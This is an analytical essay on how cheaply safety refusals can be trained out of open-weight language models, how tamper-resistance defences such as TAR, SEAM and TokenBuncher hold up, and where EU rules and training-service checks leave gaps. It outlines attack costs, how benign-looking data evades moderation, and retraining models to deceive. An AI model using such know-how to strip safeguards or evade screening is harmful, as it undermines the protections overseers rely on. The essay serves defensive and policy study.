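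Defenders sometimes need models with fewer restrictions too. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes how Hugging Face tried to analyse a break-in to its own systems by an AI agent in July 2026. The company first turned to leading commercial models, which didn't work for the job. Boudier advises security teams to set up an open model on their own machines before they need it. Hugging Face benefits when people use open models, but as the victim it also had every reason to use whatever worked. Hunter suggested to NPR that law enforcement could use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

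Another argument concerns freedom. Weidmann objects to a handful of companies deciding what an AI may discuss. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* adds that users can truly own only open models, since a company can change a closed model or withdraw access to it. Over a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed an open letter supporting open weights.

That essay is neutral about open weights but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. It argues that criminal hacking would probably start with limited damage and that governments would then react quickly. The best closed models are also about six months ahead of open ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. The essay concedes that this argument is weaker for biological weapons, because attempts are so rare that AI could go from helping slightly to helping enormously between one attempt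 and the next.

The copying of altered models weakens the argument further, because a ban after the first disaster could stop new releases but couldn't recall the models people had already downloaded. But Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open models add to the risk from closed ones, which people can also misuse. The added risk probably depends on what the next open models can do when they are released, since removing their refusals has so far taken very little time.

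## Experiments on whether defences raise the cost

Developers can't recall released weights, so they want to release models whose safeguards are hard to remove, a property called tamper resistance. In practice, they try to make harmful retraining expensive or make it ruin the model. Most of the dozens of published defences are designed to resist SFT. Two target reinforcement learning, and both did well in their developers' tests, but nobody seems to have published an independent test of either.

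### Blocking the attack or making it backfire

An attacker usually wants a model that is both willing and able to help with harm. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences by whether they try to prevent the willingness or the ability. Anchoring defences try to keep the model refusing. One of them, TAR, repeatedly simulates a short attack during training and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy would still refuse. Self-destruction defences try to make the model lose its general abilities as it learns to give harmful answers. SEAM, for example, shapes the weights so that changes that make harmful answers more probable also make ordinary answers worse.

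With either strategy, the developer has to guess how the attacker will train. SFT trains a model on fixed texts, so the developer can simulate it in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the texts, and they change as it learns. Feng and colleagues argue that this makes the course of training too variable to simulate. They attacked four earlier defences with four reinforcement learning algorithms, on the three small models from their attack comparison. None of the defences lasted more than 50 training steps.

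Reinforcement learning may not be the main reason for these failures, though. Two of the four defences, Booster and CTRAP, also weakened under SFT when Zloczower and colleagues trained for longer. They may be fragile against any attack that differs from the one their developers prepared for.

### Making every refusal the same

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, May 2025) proposes Reward Neutralization, which tries to remove the reward differences that GRPO learns from. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to answer dangerous requests with a very short refusal and no explanation. Equally empty refusals would all earn the same reward, whereas longer ones vary, and some include background information that an attacker's reward could reinforce.

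Cao trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 60 to 80 prompts for each of two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. Cao then tested them with an attack of 200 GRPO steps, using 20 new prompts per subject. A reward model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 10.

| Model | Undefended, 50 steps | Undefended, 200 steps | Defended, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
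| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.5 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 8.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

The defended models clearly scored lower, but the reason is less clear. After 185 steps of attack, one defended model answered a dangerous request with "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved", which is not a refusal. The undefended model's answer to the same request was nearly as garbled, although it was longer and mentioned more chemistry. The attack seems to have damaged both models, so some of the low scores may come from broken models rather than refusals. Cao also measured harm with the same criteria used to compute the attack's rewards, and those criteria can't show whether an answer would help anyone.

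The paper reports no test of ordinary use, so its results don't show whether, or how often, the defended models refuse harmless questions about chemistry or network security. Cao argues that the defence should work against every reward-based algorithm but tested only GRPO. A developer would need to repeat the training for each subject, because Cao trained on the two subjects separately and claims protection only for those two.

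### Less randomness, and noise underneath

Feng and colleagues built their defence, TokenBuncher, on their finding that reinforcement learning has little to learn from when a model's answers have little randomness. They gave the model 10,000 harmful prompts and rewarded it for being as predictable as possible. They also rewarded it for staying close to the original model on 800 ordinary prompts.

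Predictability alone didn't protect the models well enough. When a model almost always starts with the same refusal, the harmful alternatives become very improbable, but their ranking stays the same. Once an attack weakens the refusal, the most likely ones return. TokenBuncher therefore also adds random noise to the improbable tokens. The model rarely picks these tokens in normal use, so the noise does little damage. An attack that moves probability away from the refusal also amplifies the noise, and the model starts to write gibberish.

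Feng and colleagues report that TokenBuncher cut harmful answers by 52.4 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for RepNoise, an earlier defence, and 10.1 per cent for CTRAP. Their detailed results show a larger gap. The table averages those results over the three models, and the attack column also averages over four algorithms and two sets of harmful requests. The last two columns show how the defended models performed on school mathematics and on harmless requests from a test for needless refusals, both before any attack.

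| Defence | Harmful answers after attack | School mathematics | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 81% | 95% |
| RepNoise | 62% | 63% | 46% |
| CTRAP | 55% | 59% | 80% |
| Booster | 53% | 62% | 73% |
| SEAM | 57% | 48% | 44% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.6% | 81% | 93% |

The team ran the four earlier defences at their default settings, so better tuning might have improved their results. Even so, TokenBuncher did impressively little harm to ordinary use. It barely changed scores on a test of creative thinking, and a defended model learned number puzzles and school mathematics about as well as the original. It should also take a developer little compute to apply. The training takes twice as many steps as the team's attack, with the same number of answers per step, which suggests three or four GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model.

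The noise matters more than the rate of harmful answers suggests. Feng and colleagues attacked a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only the training for predictability. It gave harmful answers to only about 2 per cent of test requests, but it answered 47 per cent of expert questions correctly when the person asking stated a harmful purpose, compared with 8 per cent for the full defence and 65 per cent for an attacked model with no defence. With the full defence, the attack also lowered the model's school mathematics score from 88 to 69 per cent.

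### How hard its developers attacked TokenBuncher

The same team tried several attacks to get around the defence. They trained for up to 500 steps, five times as long as usual, and sampled more varied answers. They also added a reward for randomness, to reverse what the defence had taught. In every case, the model gave harmful answers to at most about 3 per cent of test requests.

When the attack used requests very different from those in the defence's training, the rate rose to about 14 per cent. That is still far below the undefended model's 45 to 79 per cent, but the protection doesn't fully carry over to new kinds of request. Feng and colleagues brought the rate back to almost zero by adding a tenth of the unfamiliar prompts to the defence's training data. A real developer couldn't do this, because the attacker chooses the prompts after the model is released.

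TokenBuncher's developers also tested an attack that used SFT before reinforcement learning. It could restore some harmfulness, but only by reducing the model's mathematical ability, and adding SEAM to the defence made that loss much worse. The developers say that TokenBuncher is no "silver bullet" and that existing defences against SFT are imperfect.

The tests provide less evidence about a well-funded attacker. Those that drew more answers per prompt used fewer prompts, so the computing per step stayed the same. Most of the models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, though the defence also held on one with 14 billion. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was harder to protect fully. With TokenBuncher, it answered about 12 per cent of harmful requests both before and after the attack, so the attack didn't make it less safe, but it wasn't very safe to begin with.

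Both defences protect refusals, and neither developer tested whether they protect other dispositions. TokenBuncher probably wouldn't protect them, because it keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts varied so that people can still fine-tune the model. Someone who wanted the model to deceive customers or invent evidence in an argument could train it on ordinary prompts, where its answers still vary enough for reinforcement learning to reward some over others.

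### Independent tests of the earlier defences

Outside researchers have tested many of the defences against SFT, and the defences performed poorly. *TamperBench* tested 21 models against nine attacks, none of which used reinforcement learning. The team tried 40 combinations of settings for most pairs of model and attack, and counted only results in which the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge.

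Five of the 21 models had a built-in defence. Every model, defended or not, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 under at least one attack. TAR was the most effective defence, lowering the highest harmfulness score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended. But the TAR model's general knowledge score had fallen from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack, partly because the model no longer followed the required answer format.

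The team then rebuilt seven defences on three 8-billion-parameter models. On two of them, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two other defences cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70.

Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. After *TamperBench* tuned Booster's settings, Booster lowered the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a weak attack resembles an accident, such as a company adapting a model with data that happens to contain some harmful examples. A defence could still help that company even if it hardly slows down someone who wants to remove the model's refusals.

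Zloczower and colleagues tested prolonged attacks rather than varied ones. They applied six defences to four models and ran the same SFT attack at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Each run went through 9,000 harmful examples three times. In all 72, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in some other runs harmfulness rose only as the model lost ability.

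An attacker may not need to train the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested the defences SEAM and TAR against well-known methods that involve no training. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, these methods raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from at most 2 per cent to between 73 and 96 per cent, depending on the test. TAR held up better, with 26 per cent on one test and 62 per cent on another. On a third test, the paper gives both 33 and 77 per cent for what appears to be the same experiment, so TAR's advantage is uncertain. TAR also cut the model's general knowledge score from 68 to 47 per cent.

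These rates are somewhat inflated because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack succeeded. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved 85 per cent of the full effect on average, so the attack doesn't depend on a large search.

Kuo and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that SEAM and TAR try to stop an attacker from teaching the model harmful behaviour, when the model already has most of the harmful knowledge. They also developed a partial remedy that includes this kind of attack in the defence's training. When they added it to TAR in a separate experiment, the success rate of the training-free attack fell from 83 to 67 per cent, and that of fine-tuning fell from 50 to 43 per cent.

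None of these three teams tested Reward Neutralization or TokenBuncher. Their results are still a reason for caution, because several of the defences that failed had also looked strong in their developers' tests. Casper and colleagues find this pattern across the field. Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, but the most that any defence has withstood in other researchers' tests is several hundred steps. Neither of the two newer defences has been tested with a broad search over attack settings like the one in *TamperBench*, and their developers report no tests against attacks that need no training, which hobbyists now use most often.

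### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to keep harmful knowledge out of a model by filtering the pretraining data, the text from which the model first learns. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and the filtered models still knew less than unfiltered ones after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. One such filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training that followed, though it also removed many harmless documents. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only after a long training run and then have to start again.

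In theory, missing knowledge should obstruct reinforcement learning more than SFT, because GRPO can't reward correct answers that the model never produces. An attacker can still use SFT to teach the model what it lacks, but needs specialist data, such as the right textbooks, to do so.

Filtering has limits even for knowledge. A model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers put a relevant document in the prompt. Casper and colleagues also report that OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss was ineffective, and that filtering for narrow scientific topics has worked less well than leaving out whole fields. Some harmful skills may be impossible to separate from useful ones, since the same knowledge helps people attack and defend a computer network.

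Filtering training text does much less to limit attitudes such as toxicity, probably because they require very little information. A model has to know what a lie is to recognise one, and a trainer can use the same knowledge to make it lie. No developer could remove every description of dishonesty from the text and still have a model that understands people.

### What an attacker would pay

Huang and colleagues put the cost of removing an undefended model's refusals by reinforcement learning on Tinker at as little as $20, and they describe defences against this as underexplored. Their own defence works only when a service runs the training, so it can't protect downloaded weights.

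Defences against SFT add very little to its price. If each of the 9,000 examples in Zloczower and colleagues' attack contained 300 tokens, training on them three times would cost less than $4 at Tinker's July 2026 price for Qwen3-8B. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

TokenBuncher may raise the cost more, but its tests give only a minimum. The ordinary attack on the 7-billion-parameter model took 100 steps and 1.67 GPU-hours. A 500-step attack, which still fails against TokenBuncher, should therefore take about 8.4 GPU-hours and cost about $42 at $5 per GPU-hour. Nobody knows what a successful attack would cost, or whether a cheaper method would work.

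| Approach | Added cost for an attacker | Who it would probably hinder | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defences against SFT | A few dollars to tens of dollars | People who weaken a model by accident | Several, mostly failures |
| Reward Neutralization | Unknown | Hobbyists who copy a GRPO recipe | None published |
| TokenBuncher | More than $40 if the attacker uses only reinforcement learning and familiar prompts | Hobbyists who copy a published recipe | None published |
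| Filtering of pretraining data | Specialist documents and the skill to choose them | Hobbyists and small teams seeking dangerous knowledge | Mixed results from different teams |

A funded organisation could probably afford any of these costs, including the specialist data. Hobbyists are easier to hinder, unless they can download a copy with the defence removed or start from a comparable model that never had one. A defence therefore keeps raising the cost only while the protected model is clearly better than the unprotected ones.

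## Which rules and service checks could notice a cheap retraining

Built-in defences add so little to the cost of retraining that someone other than the trainer may have to stop it. A developer could decline to release the weights, a training service could reject the job, a download site could remove the retrained model, and the authorities could act on what people do with it. Retraining is the hardest stage to catch. Under the European Union's usual test, someone who modifies a model with 8 billion parameters is held responsible only if the modification uses more than 240,000 times the computing needed to remove the model's refusals.

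### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies the model becomes a provider too, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

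Training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B took 1.46 million GPU-hours on H100 processors, according to Microsoft's catalogue page for the model family, *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. A third of that is about 487,000 GPU-hours, or nearly $1 million at $2 an hour. Feng and colleagues removed refusals from a model of the same size in under two GPU-hours on H200s, a slightly newer processor. The legal test counts arithmetic operations rather than hours, but the gap is too large for that or the difference in processors to matter much.

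If someone can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Reaching even the lower threshold would take tens of thousands of hours on an H100.

A well-funded attacker could also stay below the threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, so the threshold would be 700,000 hours, or about $1.4 million. OpenAI's worst-case study assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. An attacker with $1 million could spend all of it training the model in biology and hacking without reaching the threshold.

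The European Commission expects a modification large enough to meet its threshold to use a lot of data and change the model substantially, and it acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify. Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let developers adapt models without excessive regulation. The Commission wasn't trying to catch refusal removal. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. It could in principle decide that a tiny run had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but somebody planning a two-hour run has little reason to expect that.

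The Act also covers only models that somebody supplies in the course of a commercial activity, even if they supply them for free. A hobbyist who retrains a model and keeps it at home probably isn't a provider, however much computing the retraining took.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, also uses a computing threshold. It applies to developers who themselves use more than 10^26 operations on a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover a person who spends a few dollars retraining a model that someone else built.

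### Measuring behaviour instead of computing

An alternative is to measure directly how differently the modified model behaves, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an outside study for the Commission's research centre. They accept that the amount of computing used could serve as an easier proxy, but only after experiments have shown that it predicts changes in behaviour. They also warn that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of computing can produce very different changes.

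One of the measures they consider, called CAPA, compares the answers that two models give to the same multiple-choice questions:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice, and 0 means they agree no more often than two unrelated models with the same accuracy would.

Suppose a model refuses 94 of 100 harmful requests before retraining and only 21 afterwards, all among the original 94. This is roughly the change that Feng and colleagues produced in a Qwen model. If we treat each request as a question with two options, where refusing is correct, the two versions agree on 27 requests: 21 that both refuse and 6 that both answer. Chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.21 + 0.06 × 0.79, or about 0.245. The score is therefore (0.27 − 0.245) / (1 − 0.245), or about 0.03, which means the two versions are almost unrelated by this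 measure.

On a general-knowledge test, the same two versions might answer almost identically and score close to 1. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that the score depends strongly on which questions are asked, and they leave the threshold to policymakers. A regulator who used only general tests would miss the removal of a model's refusals, especially when it is done by reinforcement learning, which often leaves the model's other abilities intact. The regulator would also need a copy of the modified model, which a private user has no reason to hand over.

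### What the original developer owes

The Act puts more of the burden on the developers of the largest models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are free to download. The European Commission defends the one-third threshold by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller modifications, and refusal removal is among the most foreseeable.

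The Act requires much less of developers of small models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A developer that releases such a model under a qualifying open licence mainly has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, neither of which concerns retraining.

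The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. So far the Commission's AI Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expects to continue, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. These discussions may work with a few dozen developers, but it is hard to see how they would work with the thousand or so accounts that publish altered models on Hugging Face.

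### Checks by training services

A hosted training service is the only outside party that runs the retraining itself. As of March 2025, Microsoft's Azure had two checks. It scanned the training data and failed the job if it found harmful content above a set severity, and it tested the finished model for harmful answers before the customer could deploy it. Microsoft said the customer got a message naming the types of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and didn't pay for a job that failed the data check.

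Scanning the data catches only examples that look harmful. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises experiments that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Training on ten openly harmful examples, for under 20 cents, made the model comply with most harmful requests. The researchers then wrote examples that moderation tools didn't flag but that trained the model to be more responsive to its user. Training on 10 to 100 of these had much the same effect. A fine-tuning job needs at least ten examples, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*.

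Testing the finished model avoids this problem but can't show what the customer intended. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA training on entirely harmless data raised a model's rate of harmful responses from under 5 per cent to over 40 per cent. A service that blocks every model with weakened refusals will therefore block some innocent customers. It may not be able to help them much, because a provider who detects the damage may not know which examples caused it (*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, 2026).

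The tests can also be unreliable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model they were training to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety tests. A dataset that had passed before now failed too, with the same settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

Tinker has an acceptable use policy, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* give the company the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' work, by automated or manual review. It is unclear from the terms how much monitoring the company does. The timing of checks matters more for Tinker than for Azure, because a test before deployment is no use once the customer has downloaded the weights.

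### What a screener sees

A service can read the answers in an SFT dataset before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers during training, so the service can't check them until the run is under way.

| Training method | Visible before the run | Visible during the run |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts and the answers to imitate | Little that is new |
| Reinforcement learning with a judge model | Prompts and the judge's instructions | The model's answers and their scores |
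| Reinforcement learning with a fixed rule | Prompts and the scoring program | The model's answers and their scores |

The platform that OpenAI is winding down works roughly this way. Customers upload a dataset and, for reinforcement learning, define a grader, according to OpenAI's *Model optimization*. The grader can be a model or a Python program, and OpenAI applied moderation by default, according to the forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*.

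A judge model's instructions may reveal the purpose of the retraining, because they have to describe the wanted behaviour in words. A scoring program can be harder to interpret. If it only compares numbers or runs tests, a reviewer can check what it calculates and still not know what else the model will learn from it. The prompts may not reveal the purpose either. A filter should notice a batch of openly harmful prompts, but Russinovich and colleagues needed only one mild prompt. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom experiment, neither the historical trials nor the goal of persuading a juror would have looked suspicious, yet the models learned to invent evidence.

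During the run, however, reinforcement learning gives the service more to inspect than SFT does. As refusals weaken, the model writes harmful answers on the service's own machines, and the scores show which ones the customer is rewarding. A service that reads a sample of these answers could stop the job before it finishes, but one that checks only the upload would miss them. Reinforcement learning therefore isn't necessarily harder to screen than SFT, but the service has to screen it throughout the run.

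Tinker's design makes a cheap retraining harder to notice. Since customers keep the reward program on their own computers, the company presumably receives text and numbers but not the rule that produced the numbers. It could still read the answers and see which ones the updates favour.

An AI agent could do some of this reviewing. The agent in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) examines the original model, the trained model and the training data, then rates the risk from 0 to 10. It is instructed to check refusals, harmful responses to harmless requests, and whether bad behaviour in one field has spread to others. A service that tests only refusals would miss the last two. For reinforcement learning, it would make sense to also give the agent the scoring program and a sample of rewarded answers.

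### Rented machines and download sites

A company that rents out bare machines sees much less than a training service. It knows how many processors a customer uses and for how long, but a two-hour job on one or two processors looks like many harmless jobs. Inspecting every customer's files would be drastic and would still miss anyone who trains a small model at home. A requirement to report very large training runs could help authorities find new developers, but not someone removing a model's refusals.

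Download sites have a better chance, since they hold the finished model. The Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model as its provider, rather than the site that hosts it, but a site could still test uploads voluntarily. Sokhansanj needed only 50 unsafe requests per model to find a large average gap between altered and unaltered models. But this test would also flag base models that were never trained to refuse, and it wouldn't detect a hidden bias or a habit of inventing evidence. Uploaders now make their models easy to find by calling them "uncensored" or "abliterated", but they would have good reason to stop using those labels if sites began removing the models.

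A site or developer could instead check who downloads the original model. The European Commission still counts a licence as open if access is subject to reasonable safety measures, such as user verification, that don't discriminate unfairly. Checking users would deter some casual ones, but anyone who is approved can share the file with others.

Licences have a similar weakness. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) binds people who download the company's weights and covers "any modified version". The company therefore has grounds to object if it finds a breach, but the policy gives it no way to detect one on somebody else's computer.

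### Release or use

Because these checks have so many gaps, the main policy dispute is whether to control the release of models or what people do with them. The best argument for controlling release is that it is the last time one decision can affect every copy. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass through several rounds of modification in different countries, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable for a harm.

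Few organisations openly argue for a general ban on open models. Anthropic, which didn't sign the industry's letter in support of open weights, said it supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten calls that statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, Anthropic's condition could soon exclude the strongest open models.

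One argument for regulating how models are used, rather than whether their weights are released, is that closed models can be retrained too. Stanford HAI found that removing safeguards through OpenAI's service was just as easy and cheap as removing them from an open Llama model, and recommended that policymakers focus on downstream use instead of the distinction between open and closed models. The two cases differ afterwards, since OpenAI can cut off a customer but nobody can take back a downloaded model. Supporters of open weights also argue that criminals will get open-weight models whatever the law says. China produces the best open-weight models, so a release rule in another country would have limited reach.

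Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a recently adopted EU ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers supplying a system for this purpose, supplying one without reasonable safety measures, and using one to make such content. It doesn't depend on how much computing the training used, so someone who alters a small image generator and sells it for this purpose breaks the law even if the training took minutes. Such a rule works best where the harm leaves evidence, such as an image or a victim who complains. It works less well when someone privately asks a model how to build a bomb, because there may be no evidence until it is too late to prevent the harm.

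Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages as a partial compromise. A developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and can still change the safeguards before publishing the weights. This helps most with dangerous capabilities, which the developer can measure in advance on a copy with its refusals removed. It helps much less with dispositions, because almost any capable model could probably learn to flatter or deceive its users, and a test before release can't show which models somebody will retrain to do so. Unless governments are willing to stop the release of capable open models, they will have to deal with that kind of retraining through laws on fraud, harassment and other harmful uses.
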